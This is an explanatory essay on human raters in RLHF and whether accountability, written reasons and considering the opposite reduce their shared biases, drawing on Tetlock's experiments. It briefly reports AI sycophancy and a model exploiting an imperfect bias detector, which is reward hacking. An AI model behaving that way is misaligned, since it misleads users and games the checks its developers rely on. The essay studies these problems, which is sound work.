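# Accountability, written reasons and considering the opposite as ways to reduce bias in human raters

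## Human raters, their biases and three proposed remedies

Psychologists have proposed accountability, written reasons and considering the opposite as ways to reduce bias in human judgment. Accountability means that people expect to have to justify their judgment to someone else. Writing reasons means recording the grounds for a judgment, and considering the opposite means working out how a first judgment could be wrong. These measures could have a new use in the AI industry, where companies train their systems partly on the judgments of raters, who are paid to compare or score AI answers. If many raters share an error, the system can learn it.

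### How ratings train a system

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe it in three stages. First, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on selected questions with good answers. Next, raters read a question with two answers from the system and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives an answer a higher number the more likely raters are to prefer it. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

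Raters usually work from written guidance. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) prints the instructions for one survey, which ask people to read the whole conversation and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and harmlessness. Most of this assessment never reaches the reward model. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the data available for analysis typically consist of the question, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp and only sometimes with a code for the rater. These data don't show whether a rater checked every claim or just liked the tone.

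The step from choices to numbers follows a rule known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the rule gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Fitting the reward model means working back from raters' choices to the scores. If 70 raters in 100 choose A, the best fit scores A about 0.85 above B. Many versions multiply the gap between the scores by a constant that represents how consistently raters choose the better answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that using a fixed constant means assuming that raters stray from their real preferences at random and equally often on every question.

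### A wrong answer that sounds better

Horter and colleagues illustrate the problem using a puzzle that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Suppose a user describes a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and clever, has a philosophy degree and marched against nuclear power as a student. The user asks which is more likely: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist.

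The vivid answer is the feminist bank teller, with an explanation of how well this fits her studies and protests. The plain answer is the bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The plain answer is right. If five in a hundred women who match the description are bank tellers, at most five are feminist bank tellers. But most people given the puzzle side with the vivid answer, which uses everything the user mentioned and reads as though its writer paid attention.

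### Why a shared error is worse than a random one

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, distinguish bias, which is systematic deviation, from noise, which is random scatter. They use the example of teams at a shooting range, where a team can have either problem or both. A team is biased if its shots all land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter widely around it.

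They then turn the targets around. Someone who sees only the back, with no bull's-eye on it, can see how far the shots scatter but not whether they are off-centre. Similarly, disagreement among raters measures noise and can be computed without knowing the right answer, but measuring bias requires a known right answer. If five raters all choose the vivid answer about Linda, they agree perfectly, and a quality check based on agreement will pass all five.

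(Machine-learning papers often use "noise" more loosely, for any wrong label. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites concerns that such errors make up more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of human preferences. That figure leaves open how many of the errors raters share, which is the thing one would want to know.)

A hypothetical example shows the difference between random and systematic error. Suppose that 70% of raters, judging carefully, would choose the plain answer about Linda. If 30% of raters instead click at random, support for the plain answer falls to 64%. Its lead in the reward model shrinks, but it stays ahead, because random clicking pulls preferences towards 50% and cannot push them past it. If the same 30% always choose the answer with the vivid detail, support for the plain answer falls to 49%, and the reward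 model ranks the wrong answer higher. Collecting ten times as many labels would estimate the 49% more precisely but would not correct the ranking.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk put this in a short formula. If p₀ is the share of raters who would prefer an answer without the error, f the fraction of judgments the error touches, and δ the amount by which it moves them, the reward model learns from

p = p₀ + f × δ

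The size of this bias does not depend on the number of labels. In the paper's illustration, the error affects a fifth of the judgments and shifts them by 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the favoured answer gains about 0.12 in the reward model. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that the strain of annotation work may shift what raters reward, but the arithmetic holds for any error with a consistent direction.

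Raters who share an employer, a rulebook and a schedule may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply a standard formula from survey statistics, by which 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average error, but it makes any estimate of that error less certain. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among real RLHF raters, so the figure of 48 only illustrates how large the loss could be.

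A shared error does no harm if it affects both answers equally. For example, a rater who scores everything a point too high leaves the difference between two answers unchanged. Noise in real labels also isn't spread evenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the labels are least reliable where guidance would help most.

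The last stage of training can enlarge the error that has entered the reward model. In the idealised mathematics, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the gap is 0.12 and the system began by giving both answers equally often, it ends up giving the favoured answer 53% of the time when λ is 1, the same share as the raters. It does so 77% of the time when λ is 0.1, and 92% when λ is 0.05. These are worked examples, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the size of the effect in actual systems remains to be measured. Still, they show how training could turn a three-point lean among raters into the system's normal behaviour, whereas random error has no consistent lean to amplify.

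Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies the tendency of a system to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Training makes a behaviour more frequent exactly when that behaviour tends to go with higher reward among the answers the starting system already gives. Training strengthens this tilt but does not create it. They conclude that it comes from the learned reward, and behind that from what raters prefer. The result also implies that training has almost nothing to amplify when a system already strongly favours the right answer.

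They also suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may prefer the answer that feels kinder to the user, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct. Both causes lead to the same labels, but a remedy that works for one could easily fail to address the other.

### Three remedies

Debiasing means any measure intended to reduce a systematic error of judgment. Some measures correct the data or the reward after raters have made their choices. Horter and colleagues, for example, use a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, then give suspect choices less weight. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. Both approaches need an automatic detector for the error, and Shapira and colleagues concede that a model trained against an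 imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The three measures from psychology act on the raters before they choose.

Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify one's views (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*). *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, by Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, defines it as expecting to explain, justify and defend an evaluation to an audience. In a rating programme, raters could be told that a supervisor may ask about any of the day's choices. This should help because people who expect questions have a motive to look for weak points in their views beforehand.

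Raters who give written reasons explain, in a sentence or a paragraph, why one answer is better than the other. This should help because a choice based only on tone may look weak once the reasons are written down. In practice, written reasons are often combined with accountability. In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, a study of performance ratings, some participants had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing. Raters can also write reasons that no one else will read, and there is no obvious basis for expecting this to work as well or as poorly as writing for an audience.

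Considering the opposite means deliberately working out how one's first judgment could be wrong, or how the contrary could be true. It should help because a first impression tends to bring to mind the facts that support it, and the exercise brings up others. A rater drawn to the answer that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller would ask how the reverse could be true, and might then notice that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

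### What a remedy can change

Each of these remedies could change a rater's choices in more than one way. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish what people think (the beliefs and preferences they express) from how they think (the reasoning behind those beliefs and preferences). For raters, it helps to divide reasoning further into how much they reason and what they reason about.

Effort, meaning the time and thought a rater puts in, can make the rater surer of a wrong answer. Someone who thinks hard about the Linda problem may do so by finding more and more ways in which feminism suits her. Tetlock and colleagues describe a form of this in which people think mostly about how to justify a position they have already taken.

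Which evidence a rater looks at is separate from how long the rater spends. A rater can solve the Linda problem in a few seconds by looking at how the two groups are related instead of at her biography. For a factual answer, the equivalent might be opening the source it cites. A remedy that redirects attention could therefore improve ratings without slowing raters down, while one that only adds time might not improve ratings at all.

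A rater may also privately prefer one answer but mark another because a supervisor would approve of it. This matters more in RLHF than in many other settings because the reward model receives only the mark, so the switch affects training as much as a real change of mind would. The data improve if the supervisor is right, even though the rater has learned nothing, but if the supervisor is biased toward vivid answers, the whole team's labels may acquire that bias.

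Better accuracy on questions with known answers does not show whether raters have learned to look at different evidence or have learned what their supervisor likes. The difference matters when the work changes, because only the first may help them with a new kind of question.

Judging whether the remedies work on people requires looking at the experiments. A chapter from the US National Academies on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends carefully controlled field trials before anyone relies on it. Such trials could address some of the ordinary problems with raters, who have limited time and attention and make simple mistakes.

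People can also be misled, and RLHF rewards whatever misleads them, so raters may end up accepting more wrong answers than before. Unlike a text written for a psychology experiment, a system in training changes in response to its raters, including after they adopt a remedy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern in reward models, where correcting the reward for one flaw, such as a preference for long answers, can redirect training towards another, such as a preference for confident ones. Raters who have learned to distrust vivid detail might still trust an answer that is easy to defend to a supervisor, and a system trained on their choices would then produce more such answers, right or wrong. A remedy therefore has to improve people's judgments and keep improving them when the answers come from a system trained to please those same people.

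## How being answerable to others changes the way people think

Some early experiments on accountability found that it made people think more carefully, while others found that it made them stubborn or eager to please. In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed the social contingency model to explain when each happens. According to the model, the effect of having to justify a view depends on whether people know what their audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position.

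In their 1989 paper, Tetlock and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on how accountability affects thinking. Negotiators who expect to justify a deal to the people they represent have more trouble compromising, most plausibly because their constituents favour a tough stance and any concession looks weak. In Tetlock's earlier studies, people who expected to justify their impression of someone paid more attention to all the evidence and were more willing to revise a first impression. But in Fox and Staw's 1979 experiment on people in charge of a failing policy, those who had little job security and answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into it.

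### Conformity, self-criticism and bolstering

The model assumes that people are "cognitive misers", who like to reach a confident opinion with little mental effort. How they can do this depends on the situation.

When people know the views of those they answer to and haven't committed to a position, they can save effort by conforming to those views instead of weighing both sides. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic.

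People who must defend an opinion to an audience whose views they don't know have to consider what critics on either side might say, because they have no known view to conform to. This gives them a motive to find the weak points in their opinion first. A rating programme would want this response, which is called preemptive self-criticism.

Once people have committed to a position, moving towards the audience's view or admitting a weakness can make them look as if they lack conviction. So they spend most of their effort on reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong, which is called defensive bolstering.

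Tetlock and colleagues add that people can combine these strategies. For example, someone who doesn't know an audience's views might guess them, lean towards the guess and still look for objections. This is realistic, but it makes the model harder to refute, because some mixture could explain almost any result after the fact. A fair test has to specify the conditions and predictions in advance.

### The 1989 experiment

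Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, the death penalty, charging tuition at the University of California, and a nuclear freeze. Under the freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons.

The experiment had four conditions, which differed in the audience subjects expected. In one, the experimenters told subjects that their answers were confidential, that researchers at another institution would analyse them, and that they should identify themselves only by a number they chose. In the other three, they told subjects that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another subject in a recorded conversation. Some of these subjects learned nothing about their partner's views, some learned that the partner was consistently liberal on issues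 like the ones in the study, and some learned that the partner was consistently conservative on them.

The experimenters also varied the order of the tasks. Half of the groups had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings about each issue, and then rated each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). The other half rated the policies first and listed their thoughts afterwards. In both orders, subjects knew before they rated the policies whether they would have to justify themselves.

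To measure how people thought, the researchers scored the lists for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7, though nobody scored 7. The score depends on differentiation, the number of distinct considerations a person recognises, and integration, the extent to which the person connects them. One subject, who called capital punishment barbaric, cited the commandment against killing and couldn't see why anyone had trouble understanding this, scored 1. A subject who felt that some crimes demand the ultimate penalty, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3. A subject who explained why victims and criminals would see the issue differently, then supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes and only where guilt was beyond doubt, scored 5. Two trained scorers rated the lists and agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87), though only one of them was unaware of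 the hypotheses and of which group each list came from. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the unaware scorer's rating.

The averages were as follows. Higher attitude scores mean more liberal opinions.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
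| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The results for the unknown audience fit the model well. Among people who listed their thoughts first, those facing a stranger of unknown views scored 2.05, against 1.56 for people with no audience. They scored significantly higher than every other group. The difference appeared on three of the four issues, with a weaker trend in the same direction on tuition. Their average attitude barely changed (4.68 against 4.80), although moving to the middle of the attitude scale might have been an easier way to avoid disagreement.

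Expecting an unknown audience had the opposite effect on people who took a stand first. Their average complexity was 1.39, compared with 1.64 for people who took a stand and expected no audience. The two groups that expected an unknown audience differed only in whether they wrote before or after deciding, and their average complexity differed by 0.66, the largest effect of order for any audience.

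People who took a stand first also listed more thoughts (2.16 per issue against 1.72) on the liberal side, which most of them favoured, and their thoughts matched their stated attitudes more closely. Tetlock and colleagues interpreted this as bolstering.

Two of the model's predictions failed. Taking a stand before writing made people's thinking simpler only when they also expected to defend that stand. The model implied that commitment alone would have this effect, because people like to feel consistent even when nobody is watching. But people with no audience thought in about equally complex ways whether they took a stand before or after writing.

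People shifted toward their audience's view only when they wrote down their thoughts before stating a position. These people averaged 5.49 with a liberal partner and 4.37 with a conservative one, compared with 4.80 for people with no audience. Among people who stated a position first, the differences between audiences were small and not statistically significant. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the shifts came from a real effort to imagine the partner's perspective. An automatic shortcut should have produced shifts in either order, so the results also weaken the idea that conformity is the lazy option, at least in this experiment.

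The subjects' own politics complicate the comparison between the two known audiences. They listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and they shifted less towards the conservative partner (0.43 points) than towards the liberal one (0.69 points). People who expected a conservative listed thoughts about as evenly balanced between the two sides as people facing a stranger did, although their complexity scores were lower. So a known audience may still prompt two-sided thinking if its views clash with one's own.

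Accountable subjects also reported feeling more nervous (4.30 versus 3.11 on a seven-point scale), embarrassed and uncomfortable, but they reported liking the experiment more and having more fun.

### Complex thinking is not the same as accurate thinking

Even the highest group average for complexity was about 2 on a 7-point scale, roughly halfway between seeing one consideration and seeing two. Preemptive self-criticism in this experiment was therefore modest, such as adding a "but" to an opinion.

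The scores also measure the structure of a person's thinking, not whether the conclusion is right. For questions such as whether the death penalty is fair, the researchers had no correct answer. Raters of AI outputs often face questions that do have one, and a complex reason can lead to the wrong choice. In the Linda problem, the correct reason is that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, which is a single consideration and would probably score 1. A rater who weighed Linda's politics against her job in writing and then chose the feminist bank teller would score higher but be wrong.

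Whether self-critical thinking improves accuracy is therefore a separate question, and the evidence varies from one bias to another. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* summarises earlier work as showing that accountability can reduce biases only if people feel accountable before they begin the task, and only if the bias comes from neglecting relevant cues or from not paying attention to how they make the decision.

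### What kind of audience helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research that had accumulated by then and drew up a more detailed set of conditions. Self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience with five features:

- its views are unknown;
- it is interested in accuracy;
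- it is interested in how people reach their judgments, more than in any particular conclusion;
- it is reasonably well informed;
- it has a legitimate reason for asking.

When raters don't know a reviewer's views, as in the 1989 experiment, they can't conform to them. The other features affect whether looking for objections is worth the effort. If a reviewer cares mainly about speed, or can't tell a good reason from a bad one, a rater can satisfy the reviewer with a fluent explanation and has little cause to check the facts. Process accountability is based on interest in how people judge rather than in what they conclude.

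The audience's legitimacy matters because people can resent being questioned. *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Beck's interview with Tetlock, quotes the review's warning that people who think an audience has no right to influence them may assert their views more strongly or stop trying. Raters could well react this way if they see being checked as a pretext for cutting their pay. Tetlock says in the interview that people need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

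His reply fits the wider definition of accountability that Tetlock and Mellers (2011) use in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, part of their work on intelligence analysts. Their definition covers who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Two programmes that both "hold raters accountable" could differ in all of these respects, so there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

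*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that accountability had no significant effect on people's moral judgments, and argues that a convincing theory of how accountability reduces bias "remains elusive". Few studies are likely to satisfy every item on the list of audience features, so the list can explain why a given study found no effect. But unless researchers check the features beforehand, they could also use the list to excuse any failure to find one.

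### Changing minds or changing answers

Lerner and Tetlock also ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. The 1989 experiment offers partial evidence that it does both. Before facing a liberal partner, people listed more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than people with no audience, and those facing a conservative did the reverse, even though the experimenters had promised that the lists were confidential. When the researchers adjusted for these thoughts, the shift in public attitudes shrank but remained statistically significant. Some of the shift therefore accompanied a change in what people were thinking about, and the rest may have been a change only in what they said.

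People may have used the lists to rehearse for the conversation, which limits the evidence. Tetlock tells Beck about "elastic-band" shifts, in which people move towards an audience's views and snap back once it has gone. The 1989 experiment measured attitudes only once, while subjects still expected to talk, so it can't distinguish an elastic-band shift from a lasting one. A better test would be to cancel the conversation and ask subjects again.

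An AI developer could check whether raters' views had shifted only temporarily by asking them again after the review, since their original choices would not show this.

### Three raters

The model's predictions depend on the rater's position. A rater might have to choose between a short, correct answer and a long, well-organised one with a mistake in the middle.

Suppose first that she knows the person who wrote the guidelines likes long, organised answers. The model predicts that she will lean towards the long one. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) offers a way to put a number on this kind of pressure. It models people who rate notes on a community-moderation platform, where a contributor's future standing depends on agreeing with the platform's eventual verdict. In simplified form, the rating that a contributor gives is

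rating = ρ × own judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the contributor's own view. Suppose that a contributor privately gives a note 30 out of 100 and expects the verdict to be 80. If ρ is 0.8, the contributor reports 40. If ρ is 0.4, the report is 60, and a negative judgment has become a positive one. In the model, ρ tends to fall as a note becomes more controversial, so contributors suppress their own judgment most where people disagree and an independent opinion would be worth most. A rating programme that pays or promotes raters for agreeing with their colleagues would create a similar incentive.

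The experiment suggests that asking this rater to think before she votes might not help. People conformed to a known audience only after they had spent time writing down their thoughts. If the same holds for ratings, a notes box above the voting buttons could make her better at judging the pair as the guideline author would, and so more likely to choose the long answer. That would be useful if the author had good reasons for the preference, but it would be harmful in this case.

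Now suppose that she knows a reviewer may question her choice but doesn't know what the reviewer thinks of either answer. The model predicts that she will look for objections to both, which gives her a better chance of finding the mistake. Here writing notes before voting should help. A programme can't keep all of its preferences secret, because raters need to know what counts as a good answer, but it can publish its criteria without revealing the reviewer's opinion of the particular pair. Tetlock's 1985 chapter, *Accountability*, identified a similar arrangement as a promising direction for research. In this arrangement, which the political scientist Alexander George called "multiple advocacy", people from different parts of an organisation debate a decision without knowing what its leaders think.

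A reviewer's views may not stay unknown for long. The subjects in 1989 expected one conversation with a stranger, whereas a rater who gets weekly feedback will learn what the reviewer likes. She may also answer to several people, such as a team leader and a client, and know the tastes of only one. If five raters vote on each pair, she may doubt that anyone will ask her in particular to explain her choice. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* similarly argues, of teachers who use AI, that people feel less answerable when nobody has said who checks the work.

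Finally, suppose she votes for the long answer and only then learns that she will have to justify the choice to a reviewer. The announcement comes too late to improve that vote. According to the model, she will now look for reasons why the long answer deserved to win, such as its clear headings, and will be less likely to notice the mistake. A reviewer who read only her explanation might become more confident in a bad label. On her next pair she will expect a review from the start, which could make her more self-critical, though she may also want to stay consistent with what she has just defended.

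All of the accountable subjects in the 1989 experiment knew about the conversation before they took a stand, so the experiment did not test a surprise review. It is closer to a rating page where people click on the better answer and then explain why, knowing from the start that a reviewer will read their explanations. Subjects who likewise took a stand before explaining it gave simpler reasons when they expected an audience than when they expected none.

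## Which biases accountability reduces and which it enlarges

In the 1980s Tetlock and his colleagues tried accountability against several well-known errors, and at first it seemed to work on all of them.

### First impressions and other people's motives

In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, subjects judged the defendant in a criminal case after reading the evidence against him first, the evidence in his favour first, or a mixture. Subjects who did not expect to justify their judgment showed a primacy effect, giving too much weight to whatever they had read first. *Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) explains how this can affect prosecutors, who may form an opinion early and then question later evidence that contradicts it while accepting evidence that fits.

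Subjects who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify themselves showed no primacy effect and remembered more of it. Subjects who learned this only after reading still favoured the early evidence. Tetlock and Richard Boettger recount these results in their 1989 article *Accountability*.

Another Tetlock experiment, from 1985, tested over-attribution, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character or beliefs rather than their circumstances. Subjects read an essay on affirmative action and estimated the writer's real opinion. Some learned that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the side was assigned. An essay arguing an assigned side reveals little about its writer's opinion, but readers tend to assume the writer believes it. Subjects who knew in advance that they would have to justify their impressions were less inclined to assume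 this.

It is harder to say whether they became more accurate. *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* questions whether over-attribution is an error. One reason for doubt is that a writer who defends an assigned position with conviction may be somewhat more likely to hold it than one who defends it badly. If so, the right inference about the writer's view is small but not zero, and people who infer less than before could end up inferring too little.

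Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used questions with known answers, which makes their results easier to interpret. They showed subjects how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. One group answered anonymously, one learned before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their responses, and one learned this after seeing them. The group that knew beforehand described the test-takers in more complex terms and predicted their answers more accurately than the other two groups. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. Tetlock and Boettger attribute the improvements in accuracy and confidence to these subjects' more complex thinking.

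Increasing accountability may be less effective if a person has already indulged a bias, according to University of Notre Dame research described in Lab Manager's *Workplace Bias Suppression Can Be Difficult to Sustain, Study Shows*.

Time pressure may work against accountability. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers on primacy effects, ethnic stereotyping and anchoring (the influence of a number seen earlier on a later estimate). They proposed that all three happen when people stop considering alternatives too soon, and hypothesised that a tight deadline makes people stop sooner while fear about how their judgment will fare keeps them going. Tetlock and Mellers cite this work as evidence that accountability makes people take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously.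 On this account, a programme that reviews raters' choices but pays them by the item would give them reasons both to keep considering alternatives and to stop early.

### Flattering oneself and trusting a machine

People also tend to rate their own work generously, and Sedikides and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether accountability would reduce this tendency. Students wrote a one-page essay on a question such as whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded it on criteria such as clarity, style and logic. Before grading, some were told that they would have to defend their grades to a graduate student, and others that their grades were confidential.

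In all four experiments the accountable students graded themselves lower. The difference was small in the first, 6.31 against 6.82 on a nine-point scale. In the second, which used 11 grades, accountable students gave themselves 7.71 against 9.43, roughly a B against a B-plus or A-minus. The second experiment also presented Chris Becker as either a prize-winning writer or a high school student. Students graded themselves lower when Becker was the prize-winning writer, but accountability lowered the grades in both cases.

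The third experiment tried to separate the effect of accountability from the effect of being identifiable. Students who expected to defend their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. Students who had to justify their grades in writing, but anonymously, averaged 7.94, which was not significantly different from the 8.27 averaged by students who didn't have to justify theirs. The separation was imperfect, because only 28 of the 49 anonymous students who answered a check question believed that they would have to justify their grades, against 40 of 45 in the identified group. Some of the anonymous students apparently didn't feel accountable if nobody would know who they were.

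The reviewer's manner also mattered in the last experiment. Accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.37 when they expected a harsh, judgmental Becker and 7.78 when they expected a relaxed, uncritical one. Students who were not accountable averaged 7.79. If raters respond the same way, an uncritical supervisor will have little effect on them.

Accountable students graded their own essays less generously, but nobody else graded the essays, so it is unclear whether the lower grades were more accurate. The students may also have been trying to look modest to Becker. Sedikides and colleagues concede that their measure can't distinguish a change in how the students saw themselves from a change in how they wanted to appear.

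Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) studied errors closer to the work of raters, who may have software to help them. In a simulated flight task, an automated aid gave subjects advice. People with such an aid can miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow a wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it. Subjects who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors. Subjects could avoid both errors by checking the other instruments.

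### Errors that more thought does not cure

Itamar Simonson and Peter Nye (1992) tested accountability on a wider range of decision errors and found that it often made no difference. For example, it had no effect on people's tendency to ignore sample size.

A puzzle by Tversky and Kahneman shows why this error is hard to correct. A large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15. Over a year, which hospital records more days when over 60% of the babies are boys? Most people say the numbers would be about the same. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. If boys and girls are equally likely, this happens on about 15% of days at the small hospital and about 7% at the large one.

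Simonson and Nye proposed that having to justify an answer helps only if people can tell which answer a critic would object to. Someone who has never learned that small samples vary more can't anticipate the objection, however long they think. They might well defend "about the same" carefully, arguing that the chance of a boy doesn't depend on the hospital.

Ruscio (2000) ran an experiment with 112 people on clinical prediction, which means forecasting something about a patient from information in a file. Accountability improved how well people judged their own confidence under some conditions, but it was unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions. This only partly agrees with Tetlock and Kim, who found improvements in both. The tasks differed, and it may be easier to notice one's uncertainty about a patient than to work out how much weight each item in the file deserves. Ruscio also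 notes that clinicians' predictions are less accurate than statistical ones, which suggests that the difficulty lies in combining the information correctly, and being conscientious does little to help with that.

### How irrelevant details weaken a conclusion

In 1989, Tetlock and Boettger looked for an error that accountability would make worse. They chose the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details added to relevant evidence weaken a justified conclusion. In earlier experiments, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and others had found that people made confident predictions about a student's grades when they knew only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People who also knew details such as how many plants he kept made more moderate predictions.

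The usual explanation is that people predict by how closely the student resembles their picture of someone who gets poor grades. Studying for three hours a week fits that picture, but playing tennis and keeping plants are not part of it, so each of these details makes him look less like a typical poor student. But keeping plants is unrelated to his grades, so it should not have changed the prediction.

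Tetlock and Boettger reasoned that careful thinkers could be more vulnerable to this. Accountability had helped in the earlier experiments by making people use more of the information they had, but in this one much of the information was useless.

The researchers first had to establish which details were irrelevant. They asked 45 students to rate about a hundred items, and kept an item as irrelevant only if at least 80% judged that it had no value for the prediction. Another 15 students confirmed that the details were still uninformative when combined. A further 40 checked that the details did not suggest an average student, because that would have made it reasonable to move predictions towards the average.

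The main experiment had 160 students, ten in each condition. They read about Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and predicted his grade average on the American scale, where 4.0 is the top. Some learned only the hours. Others also read irrelevant details (Robert is cheerful, his friends consider him honest, he plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and he has never dated anyone for more than two months). Others read extra evidence that pointed to the same prediction as the hours, such as his enjoyment of intellectual activities if he studied a lot, and the rest read evidence that pointed the other way. Everyone had five minutes to write down their thoughts before predicting. They could ignore the information and predict the university's average of about 3.0.

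The accountable subjects learned before reading anything that they would later give a tape-recorded interview about how they formed their impressions. The others were told that nobody, including the experimenter, could trace their answers to them.

The students also read about David, a psychotherapy patient, and rated how likely he was to be a child abuser on an 11-point scale, where 6 was the average. The useful evidence was either violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, or voluntary work at a school and a wish to adopt a second child. The irrelevant details included his IQ of 110 and a skiing injury.

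The table shows how far the students' predictions were from the average, in grade points for Robert and scale points for David. A larger number means a more definite prediction.

| | Useful evidence only | Irrelevant details added | Opposing evidence added | Supporting evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert, not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Robert, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
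| David, not accountable | 2.35 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 2.65 |
| David, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant details moved all the students' predictions towards the average, but accountable students' predictions moved much further. Predictions about Robert kept about 55% of their distance from the average without accountability and about 18% with it. For David the figures were 62% and 18%. With only ten students per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern was the same for Robert and David.

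Accountable students also treated irrelevant details almost like opposing evidence. Their predictions about Robert were 0.11 from the average after the irrelevant details and 0.08 after evidence that contradicted his study habits. Students who were not accountable distinguished between the two more clearly (0.32 and 0.18).

The students' notes suggest how this happened. One took Robert's two-month dating record as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed he was superficial, and a third thought his tennis showed energy, which would help him at college. They were looking for significance in each fact, as people might when they expect to explain their impressions to an interviewer.

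### Was it only caution?

A simpler explanation is that people who expect to be questioned avoid definite answers. A prediction near the average is easy to defend, so they might have stayed near the middle of the scale without thinking any differently.

Tetlock and Boettger reject the idea that accountable students were merely playing safe, because those students became more moderate only in some conditions. When students had only the useful evidence, accountable ones were no closer to the average than the others (0.62 against 0.58 for Robert, and 2.55 against 2.35 for David). When they had extra supporting evidence, accountable students made more extreme predictions, clearly so for David (3.65 against 2.65), which people playing safe wouldn't do. Accountable students did report slightly less confidence in their predictions, about 0.3 points on average in each case. They may therefore have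 been somewhat more cautious in general, but that can't explain the dilution.

Tetlock and Boettger's explanation is that accountability made students think in more complex ways, which led them to use the irrelevant details. The evidence for this is partial. Among students who read irrelevant details, those who were accountable wrote more complex notes about Robert than those who were not (2.10 against 1.50 on the seven-point scale for integrative complexity). When students read only the study hours, the two groups' notes were nearly equal in complexity. Students with more complex notes made more moderate predictions when the details were irrelevant, with a correlation of −0.46 for both Robert and David. With extra supporting evidence, the correlation was weakly positive.

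Tetlock and Boettger then checked how much of accountability's effect remained after they allowed for the complexity of students' notes. Among students who read irrelevant details about Robert, the correlation between being accountable and making a definite prediction shrank from −0.36 to −0.21. For David it shrank from −0.35 to −0.23. Complexity therefore accounted for about a third of the link. Tetlock and Boettger describe the support for their explanation as moderate at most. They also measured complexity but did not manipulate it, so whatever made students write complex notes may also have made their predictions moderate.

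### Is dilution a mistake?

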